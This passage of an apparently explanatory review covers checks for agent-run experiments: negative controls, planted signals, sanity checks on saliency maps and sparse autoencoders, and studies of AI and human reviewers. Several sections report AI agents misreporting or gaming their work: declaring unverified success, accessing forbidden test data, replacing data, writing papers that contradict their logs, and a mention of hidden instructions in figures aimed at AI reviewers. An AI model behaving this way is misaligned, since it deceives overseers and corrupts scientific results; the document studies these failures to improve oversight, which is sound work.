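That second result is the basis of a useful negative control. If the checker shuffles the labels and retrains the model, accuracy on new images should fall to chance. With 1,000 test images, half of them showing pneumonia, chance is 50% and the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a score between 47% and 53% is unremarkable, while a higher one suggests leakage.

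The checker needs to shuffle the diagnoses first and then repeat every step of the analysis. In the earlier example of 10,000 genes unrelated to a disease, the leak occurs when the researcher picks the 20 best matches using every patient's diagnosis. If the checker shuffles after that step, accuracy falls to chance and the leak goes unnoticed. Even in the right order, shuffling won't expose a feature such as blood pressure drugs in a study predicting high blood pressure, because it also breaks the link between the drugs and the diagnosis.

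To plant an effect, the checker adds a pattern that the analysis must find. Suppose they put a small white square on every X-ray file that shows pneumonia. A model should then classify nearly all the test images correctly. The squares also reveal mismatched labels. The bug that gave every image after number 7,000 a different patient's diagnosis would, by chance, give about half of the last 1,000 training images the wrong label, so the checker would find around 500 images whose square and label disagree. Planted effects are especially useful when an agent reports that a method made no difference, because they show whether the experiment could have detected a difference.

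Finally, the agent can reproduce a published baseline before it tests anything new. If the score is several points too low, there are fewer places to look for the fault than there will be later. The acceptable gap depends on how much scores vary between seeds. A match is weaker evidence if both experiments used the same software, because they may share a bug.

### Explanations that didn't depend on the model

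A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's prediction. A doctor might use one to check whether a model relied on the lungs or on a hospital's stamp in the corner. People had often judged these maps by how convincing they looked, but Adebayo and colleagues tested them with negative controls.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods for mapping which parts of an image most affect a classifier's output. The researchers took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, with random values. They started at the output and worked back one layer or block at a time, redrawing the map after each step. A map that explains the model should change as the model loses what it learned. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same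 even after the researchers had randomised the whole network, so they could not have helped anyone find a fault in the model.

Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks. The ranking of pixels by importance also stayed similar when they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, but the similarity vanished almost at once when they included that sign. The method multiplies its measure of importance by the image itself, so the bird stays visible regardless of what the model has learned. The researchers also found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, produced pictures much like some of the maps.

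*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends partly on how the checker randomises the model's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative in practice. A clear failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass.

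### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, ran into the same problem. A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept, such as legal terminology. Nobody knows the true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. To compute one such score, a language model describes a feature in words, and then a model uses the description to predict which text activates the feature.

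Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had randomised. Although these models had no learned knowledge of language, their features often scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from trained models, especially at larger model sizes. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, the score fell close to chance. The scores therefore measured something, but often something that a model has before any training, perhaps because the text itself has so much structure. The scores also did not reflect that features from randomised models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

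In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added a known-answer test. They built artificial data from 3,200 features they had defined and trained four autoencoder designs on it. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which looks respectable, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

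On real language models, the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values. One version scored 0.87 for the quality of its descriptions, against 0.90 for normal training, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's answers. That version could still learn, however, because each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variation reproduced fell from 85% to 58% in one design, and the editing score in another fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Learning therefore does raise the scores, but not by enough for a high score to show that an autoencoder has found real features.

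Researchers have since used random baselines on other claims. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) tested a model of cell biology and found that 39% of random directions looked meaningful by its measure, compared with 9% to 13% of trained features. Other claims held up under similar tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find readable features without an autoencoder. It ran the same search on untrained versions of three models and found none of 175 features in two of them and 11 in the third. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) replaced its autoencoder with random directions and still detected the effect of fine-tuning, so that finding doesn't depend on whether the autoencoder's features are real. However, it tried only one set of random directions.

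### LIGO's secret false signal

In 2010 physicists ran a known-answer test on the entire collaboration behind two detectors, LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy. The detectors were built to measure gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that nobody had yet observed directly. A few members of the collaboration had permission to secretly add false signals to the data. The analysts knew this could happen, but not whether or when it would.

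On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded what looked like two collapsed stars spiralling together. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how the analysts worked out whether noise could have caused it. They shifted the data from one detector in time by more than a gravitational wave would need to travel between the sites. A real wave can't produce a match between shifted records, so any match must be a coincidence. This is a negative control, and the analysts could repeat it with thousands of different shifts. In total, the shifted data amounted to about 200,000 years of observation and contained five coincidences at least as strong as the candidate:

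200,000 / 5 = one false alarm in 40,000 years

The analysts had searched six categories of signal, any of which could have produced a false alarm, so they divided the expected time between false alarms by six and got about 7,000 years. Even this estimate was cautious, because all five coincidences paired one detector's recording of the candidate with noise in the other.

To test the search for gravitational waves, a small team secretly moved the mirrors of the LIGO and Virgo detectors to imitate a wave. The two collaborations found no fault in the instruments, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They learned that the signal was false on 14 March 2011, when they opened an envelope in front of 300 people. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* counts the exercise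 as a success, because the analysis had found a signal that was really in the data. The exercise also tested parts of the search that a test of the code alone could not, including the alerts to telescopes and the internal review.

The analysts at first placed the source in the wrong part of the sky and thought it was probably two black holes, when the team had simulated a black hole and a neutron star. Within hours they traced both errors to the software that had created the false signal, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts accounted for these bugs, they recovered the right values.

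LIGO analysts also routinely add many simulated mergers to the recorded data and count how many the search finds at each distance. After they removed the false signal, the 2010 search had no detections. Because they knew how sensitive the search was, they could still calculate an upper limit on how often such mergers happen. An agent that reports "no improvement" could make its result more informative in the same way.

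### One experiment, checked step by step

Suppose an agent reports that its new method classifies 96% of the X-ray test images correctly, against 94% for the baseline. A checker who has the code and data might run the following tests.

1. **Published baseline.** The baseline's own paper reports 90%, so the agent's 94% is surprisingly good. The agent credits careful tuning. That is possible, so the checker makes a note and carries on.
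2. **Starting loss.** The log shows 0.70, close to the expected 0.69.
3. **Small batch.** The loss on eight images falls to 0.001, so the model can learn.
4. **Shuffled labels.** The checker gives each patient a random diagnosis, applies it to all of that patient's images, and repeats the split, the training and the test. Accuracy should be about 50%, but it is 58%.

The labels are now random, so the model can beat chance only by recognising patients it saw in training. If it recognises a share q of the test images and guesses the rest, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2. An accuracy of 58% gives a q of 0.16, or about one test image in six. The checker reads the splitting code and finds that it splits the data by image rather than by patient.

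After the checker corrects the split, the shuffled-label control scores 49%, the baseline 90% and the new method 91%. The surprisingly good baseline was the first sign of the leak. A baseline that scores too high deserves as much attention as one that scores too low, which people already tend to investigate.

The remaining gain of one point could easily be luck. To find out how small a gap the experiment could have detected, the checker simulates pairs of methods that have a known gap and disagree on 5% of the 1,000 images, then runs the agent's statistical test on each pair. The test detects a true gap of two points about 80% of the time, but a gap of one point only about 30% of the time. The evidence no longer supports the agent's claim, but a small improvement is still possible.

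The order of the tests can save work, because once a claim fails one test, nobody needs to run the rest to reject it. For models that read brain recordings, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) first checks whether the model beats a stronger simple baseline. It then checks statistical uncertainty and overlap with the training data, and leaves the tests with random weights and shuffled labels until last.

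### What a passed check is worth

How much should a pass reassure anyone? Suppose that 20 of every 100 agent-run experiments have a serious fault, and that a check catches 70% of faulty runs but also fails 5% of sound ones. Of the 20 faulty runs, 14 fail and six pass. Of the 80 sound runs, four fail and 76 pass. The chance that a run has a serious fault despite passing is therefore:

6 / (6 + 76) ≈ 0.07

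A pass cuts the risk that the result is wrong from 20% to about 7%. A failure raises that risk to 14/18, or 78%, which justifies an investigation but isn't proof of an error.

The risk that remains after a run passes depends as much on the starting risk as on the check. If half of all runs had a serious fault, 24% of those that passed would still have one. If the check caught only 20% of faults, a pass would lower the risk only slightly, from 20% to 17%.

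A second check with the same rates would reduce the 7% to about 2%, but only if the two checks miss different faults. The starting-loss check and the small-batch test both test the training code, so a run that passes one will often pass the other, and neither is much use for detecting leakage. Adding a shuffled-label control would usually help more than adding another test of the training code. Running more checks also causes more false alarms. With ten independent checks that each fail 5% of sound runs, about 40% of sound runs would fail at least one.

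The 70% catch rate is an assumption. Researchers can measure the real rate only by running a check on experiments with known faults, and the rate will differ between kinds of fault.

### Faults that nobody anticipated

These checks are limited because people design them for the faults they already have in mind. Research Agora, a set of tools for checking AI-assisted papers, lists what each of its checks doesn't verify. For instance, its comparison of code with paper can't show whether the design suited the question or whether someone picked the best of many runs.

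Some checks catch a wider range of faults because they test for a consequence that many faults share. Luo and colleagues, for example, flipped test labels to detect whether AI systems were looking at the answers, and instead found them replacing the data. Shuffling labels can likewise expose a leak whose cause the checker had not thought of.

A result can pass well-chosen tests and still mean nothing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined software that looks for simpler descriptions of physical systems. A standard requirement is that the simplified description can predict its own future. A description that sets everything to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It always failed a second requirement, that the description preserve measurable facts about the original system.

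The same paper shows that rejecting every fake isn't enough either. One test of autoencoder features rejected all 16 meaningless features that the researchers had constructed. But when they removed each accepted feature from the model's computation, the removal had the specific effect implied by the feature's label in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for matched controls. The test was therefore informative, but more than half of the labels it accepted lacked this support.

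### Agents that ignore a check or prepare for it

A failed check doesn't help if the agent reports the result anyway. Fei and colleagues conclude that current agents can't check what they produced against what they found and revise it when it doesn't hold up. They didn't test whether the software around a model could make up for this.

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) tried taking the decision about whether a task had succeeded away from the agent. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted eight small tasks, such as training an image model. When it could declare success itself, it did so on all eight, and Chen could verify none. Chen then added two gates. Before a run, the agent had to state what evidence would prove success. Afterwards, a program checked that the run had finished and produced the promised files and, if the plan required it, that measurements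 fell within a stated range. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth before it ran. The eight tasks took 26 minutes instead of 24.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Saving evidence was optional in the version without gates, so the zero shows only that the agent left no proof, and it may still have done the work. The first gate may also have stopped sound work, because the task it blocked had a placeholder in its plan but passed in a version with only the second gate. Chen ran each task once per version, with a model that is now far out of date.

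More importantly, these gates mainly test whether evidence exists. The X-ray experiment with duplicate patients would have passed, because it had finished, saved its files and produced a plausible accuracy. The design is still useful, because a laboratory could require a shuffled-label run at the same gate and have a program withhold the result if accuracy stays above chance.

An agent that knows which checks are coming can also prepare for them. If it has to reproduce a baseline of 90%, it can try new seeds until one run reaches that number. The checker can make this harder by running the test themselves, on a copy of the data that the agent never sees, and by varying what they plant. LIGO kept its false signal secret for a similar reason, since analysts who knew its date might have treated it differently.

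### When the check is wrong

Checks are experiments too, and they can have bugs. The false signal LIGO used as a check had two bugs. The agent that reported 41 of 41 runs complete had written a completion check that contained the same error it was meant to detect.

A control can also rest on a false assumption. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed giving each word a random part of speech and training the probe on those labels too. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels, it may be memorising words instead of reading grammar from the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied this control to a new kind of probe, which scored about 94% on the real labels and 74% on the random ones. This made it look like the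 least trustworthy probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The control wrongly assumes that the model's activity contains no information about the random labels. It does contain some, because the activity helps identify the word and each word always had the same random label.

A control that targets one shortcut is easier to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying part of a model's internal state into another run would succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

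The best protection is to test the check itself on a case where the answer is known. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, asked whether a model's decision to refuse a request was related to its representation of morality. The measure ran from 0 to 1, and a low score would normally have meant "unrelated". But patterns already known to concern morality scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 needed to stand out from random patterns. The measure failed to detect morality at that point in the model, so a low score for refusal would not have shown that the two were unrelated. A checker can test a shuffled-label test in the same way, by first running it on a copy of the experiment with the same patients deliberately placed in both sets. If the copy passes, the test needs fixing before anyone relies on it.

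## How well language models find errors in experiments

A language model can do much of this checking, but its performance depends heavily on what it can read. A report-only reviewer reads only the finished paper, as most human peer reviewers do. A record-based reviewer also opens the code, logs and data, and may rerun parts of the experiment. In the X-ray study with duplicate patients, a report-only reviewer could at best ask whether any patient had more than one X-ray, while a record-based reviewer could compare patient numbers to find any patients who were in both the training and test sets.

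The accuracy of Luo and colleagues' auditor rose from chance to 74% once it had the logs and code, which was early evidence of this difference. Newer tests with stronger models show the difference more clearly.

### The same auditor with and without the record

DiscoveryAgent is a research agent that saves every action, program and intermediate result in a series of checkpoints. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could use this record to catch false claims. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An "audit agent" then had to find the false ones. The researchers repeated the test with different sets of 25 altered claims.

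They scored the audit agent with F1, which combines recall, another name for the detection rate, with precision, the share of reported errors that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors and raises five false alarms has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 12/17, or 0.71, which gives an F1 of 0.65. An F1 of 1 requires finding every error and raising no false alarms.

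With the record, an audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965, about what it would get by finding 24 of the 25 false claims and raising one false alarm. With only the report, the same model scored 0.268, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims. It can't have found more than about ten of the 25 false claims on average. An inflated number often contradicts nothing else in a report, so even an excellent reader may have nothing to notice.

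Two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, did almost as well as Sol when they had DiscoveryAgent's record, so access to the record mattered far more in this test than the choice of model.

The organisation of the record mattered too. The researchers ran the same test on two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, whose records were less orderly. The auditors scored lower on both, and the weaker models fell further behind. Sol's auditors missed some errors even though the evidence was there:

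- One altered claim raised the share of data available in a particular band of light from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the data summary merely pointed to another file that held the true value.
- Another cut the rate at which a model confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine auditors caught it. The correct figure was in the output of a notebook and not in the main results table.
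- The researchers also deleted a warning that the coding agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

The audit agent also helped the researchers find a fault that nobody had planted. In a project on how mutations affect proteins, DiscoveryAgent had been told not to access the test data. The audit agent traced some saved predictions to a download of that data and identified the research round in which the download happened. The researchers went back to the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and restarted from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the data.

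Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and they note that their scores measure how well it detects errors in the record, not whether the science is correct. Every altered claim contradicted something in the record, but a result produced by a silent bug might not.

### Polished papers with weak experiments

A reviewer that reads only the report can also be too generous. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, researchers had three agents write 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The three agents' averages were 0.42 to 0.86 points lower when other AI reviewers could also see the code and logs. The researchers then inspected the work themselves and found that 5% of the papers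 by Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code contradicted their own run records. They judged that none of the 117 met the standard of a top conference.

The two kinds of reviewer used different software and instructions, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop. But the report-only reviewer was also poor at judging human papers. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. Even the reviewers with access to the code were more generous than people. For example, they credited papers for honestly reporting negative results, which the human inspectors did not count as a strength.

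The 936-agent research community had a similar problem with its journal. According to Maier, referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected papers disclosed the limitation, but the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. All 21 text-only judge set-ups in the study also failed a sanity check with scrambled words.

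A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. The criticisms were therefore useful leads, but the referees' ratings of their severity were unreliable.

Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer that accepts the text without checking it. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, cites Retraction Watch reports of published figures that contained hidden instructions meant to steer AI reviewers.

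### A hundred planted errors

Many errors are visible in the paper itself, and a better model can find more of those. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

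The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had registered their plan in advance, and their assurance that they had reported every measure and every exclusion. This weakness matters for agent-run research because an agent that trains 20 models and mentions only the best also leaves out information without making a visible mistake.

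Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run that caught 71 planted errors. The other comments could be real flaws in the original papers, repetitions or mistakes, and nobody has checked which. A language model also did most of the matching between comments and planted errors, so differences of a few errors between systems mean little.

Language models have improved quickly on a similar test in economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on public policy studies that each contained one known error. The best models found about five in six of the errors by February 2026, up from around 30% for the first "reasoning" models about eighteen months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Models did worse when a paper had more than one error, and their stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a person could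 skip the review.

The choice of model clearly matters when the reviewer has the relevant evidence, but a better model can't make up for missing logs.

### The cost in false alarms

A reviewer can raise its detection rate by objecting more often. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, asked language models to review short programs that had passed a visible set of tests. Some were faulty and failed a second, hidden set. One reading by the main auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0% but flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Twenty readings pooled from three families of models caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, the pooled reviewers would find about five of them and wrongly flag about 32 others.

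These faults were harder than average to find because the programs had passed the visible tests. Many may also have been impossible to identify with confidence. Of the 57 faulty programs that none of the three families flagged, 44 involved behaviour that the instructions did not specify, according to two AI raters.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect too. On scientific code, Dong's auditor wrongly flagged 68.7% of correct programs when its instructions opened with the whole research problem. When the instructions focused on the single step the program was meant to perform, the false alarm rate fell to 36.0%, but the detection rate also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate and the instructions used.

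*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest expert assessment of criticisms written by AI. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could also open any code submitted with a paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
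|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their criticisms were more often important. One reason may be that each AI could make only five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI, but it could also have helped the models by making them leave out minor points. When two of the scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance only 60% of the time.

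These percentages are not detection rates, because nobody knew how many flaws the papers contained. The models are about a year old. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding a specialty's conventions, losing track of long documents, or exaggerating small problems.

False alarms add up when someone reviews a whole field. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own mistakes. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, had looked at a few that concerned papers he knew. The first on the list disputed a paper's claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. He checked too few papers to estimate the false alarm rate for all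 872, but dismissing each false alarm took an expert.

### When reviewers miss the same errors

An obvious remedy for missed errors is a second reviewer. If each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But some errors are hard for both. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

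m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, this is 21.6%. Out of every 100 errors, the second reviewer would catch about eight that the first had missed, instead of 21.

Dong's results show the same problem with repeated readings by one model. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching a fault, eight readings would catch about 60% of faults (1 − 0.893⁸), but they caught half that. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper and found no additional errors by repeating the run, though different settings might have produced more variety.

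Using a different model helps more. The general-purpose models in Litvak's test together caught 91 errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. But models from different companies still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong answer. This tendency was stronger among models with the same developer or underlying design, and among more accurate models, so better models may be less independent as checkers.

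Two 2026 studies measured how similar language models' errors are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

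These studies concern answers to questions, so their correlations can't simply replace ρ in the formula above. There is less direct evidence about reviewers. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper and found that about 21% of pairs from different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for human reviewers. The AI reviewers notice similar things, so they probably also overlook similar things.

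The legal test suggests pooling every reviewer's objections instead of taking a vote, which fails when most models share a mistake. Pooling needs only one reviewer to be right, but it also collects everyone's false alarms, so it works best when someone can settle each objection with little effort, as the guest editor did by running scripts. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a result is sound. Looking for contradictions in their answers doesn't solve this, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a shared error can be internally consistent.

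### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these detection rates depend on which errors someone chose to plant. The models quickly found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made a harder one. The score of 71 therefore partly reflects how hard Litvak made the test. The score also gives each planted error equal weight, though nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If models are worst at finding the most common kind, the score overstates how well they find errors in real papers.

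In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) found such a gap in their own system, in which 30 agents write and check a paper. The researchers deliberately pointed citations at the wrong source and widened claims beyond the evidence, and the system's auditors flagged every case. Two people then examined five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single agent. The numbers were almost always right, but some claims went too far. A sentence might refer to "linear classifiers" when the study had tested only one type. The researchers then made the system list what each study had not tested, and its auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three. Because they wrote this rule after seeing the sentences, it may do less well on new papers.

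Planted errors can also be easier to find because the truth remains somewhere in the record, as it did in the DiscoveryAgent test. Dong tried to make the errors harder to find. In one set of 49 cases, the report, results file and run log disagreed, and a simple program that traced each number to its source flagged all of them. In another 25, the same wrong result appeared in all three places. The program flagged none of these, but a language model flagged 23, and 21 of its objections identified the real fault. Reviewing the record can therefore catch more than mismatched numbers, although Dong had constructed these faults too. Some of the auditor's objections to supposedly clean examples were also right, because Dong had introduced defects by accident, so apparent false alarms need checking before they are counted as false.

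There is much less evidence about natural errors. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have stopped, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so they may have been harder to find than most planted ones. But they were in the code of a running service, where a serious bug eventually causes a visible failure, whereas a silent bug in an experiment may never cause one. The estimate also doesn't include how often the reviewer would have objected to harmless changes.

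No one seems to have published a comparable figure for natural errors in agent-run experiments. Researchers could have experts search each run record in a random sample of experiments for faults, then count how many of those faults a model finds. The result would depend on the experts, because a fault they missed would not count against a model that also missed it, and might count as a false alarm if the model reported it.

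## How well people find errors, alone and with AI help

Experts miss errors, even though researchers often use their judgement as the standard for AI checkers. Medical journals have measured this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers missed.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, 1998). The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two errors. A few found four or five, and many found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports didn't change how many they found.

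*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial at the *BMJ*, which had a similar result. The researchers recruited 607 reviewers and sent them three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Short training courses had little effect.

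The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning participants to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, such as a weak justification for doing it. Readers can see biased assignment, a well-known fault, in the methods section, but they need knowledge from outside the paper to judge the context.

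These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. But reviewers also miss many naturally occurring errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### What makes a strong checker?

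If finding errors is a skill, some people should be reliably better at it than others. The *BMJ* trial provides some evidence that they are. Suppose every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each of the nine major errors in the first paper. Luck alone would then spread their scores with a standard deviation of:

√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.4 errors

*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that the actual figure was 1.9. Reviewers therefore differed more than chance would explain, although some may have spent more time on the paper.

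It is harder to predict who will review well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank, experience leading funded research, and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Experience may not help either. Science News' *Peer review* reports that in Callaham's later analysis of 14 years at one journal, reviewers got slightly worse over time.

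Other evidence favours statistical knowledge. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data showing that editors gave higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology. Both findings could be true, since a short course is different from a career spent analysing data. Editors' ratings are also an imperfect measure, because an editor who doesn't know about an error can't mark a reviewer down for missing it. A laboratory would learn more about who its best checkers are by planting errors and seeing who finds them than by looking at CVs.

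Errors are no easier to find in code than in papers. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so the developers differed partly in how willing they were to report a flaw.

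One advantage of human checkers is that they notice different things from one another. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's criticisms of the same paper, so adding reviewers should catch more errors. But differences in judgement also make verdicts less consistent. They cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

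### Eight researchers and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues tested whether AI help makes people better at checking agent-run research. They took a partly finished DiscoveryAgent project on predicting the effects of protein mutations and had AI write it up as an academic paper. Language models then proposed 75 ways to make the paper misrepresent the code or logs. The researchers discarded duplicates, easy errors and errors that nobody could reasonably find in the time available, which left 36.

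Eight machine learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper as they would for a conference. The team assigned them at random to two groups of four. One group had the paper and the code, and could search the code for keywords but could not use AI tools. The other group also had DiscoveryAgent's full record and an audit agent that could answer questions about it but could not change or rerun anything.

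| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The average of 0.25 means one person in the first group found one planted error and the other three found none. The second group found 14 times as many, but 3.50 out of 36 is less than 10%. Together, the four people in that group found at most 14 different errors out of the 36.

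Reports that matched no planted error may still have been correct, because an AI wrote the paper and the paper probably had other flaws. Nobody checked those reports, so the study doesn't show how the audit agent affected false alarms. In one session, the agent flagged a numerical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim after the participant pointed to a figure showing that the two numbers measured different things.

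With four people in each group, the study can't estimate the benefit precisely. The smallest p-value a two-sided rank test can produce with groups this small is 2/70, or about 0.03. The groups also differed in two ways, because the second had both an AI tool and a fuller record. If some of the planted errors contradicted only the logs, the first group had no way to confirm them. Few researchers would now review unfamiliar code without AI, so banning it made the first group weaker than a typical reviewer.

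The better group still missed so much probably because participants had only an hour, the researchers had removed the easy errors, and participants had to decide what to ask. In the team's other test, an audit agent that judged every claim on a list of 50 found nearly all the false ones. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that people should have the agent check every claim in a paper before they ask their own questions. The human study had no condition in which the audit agent worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the people contributed.

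### Conferences that let agents check the code

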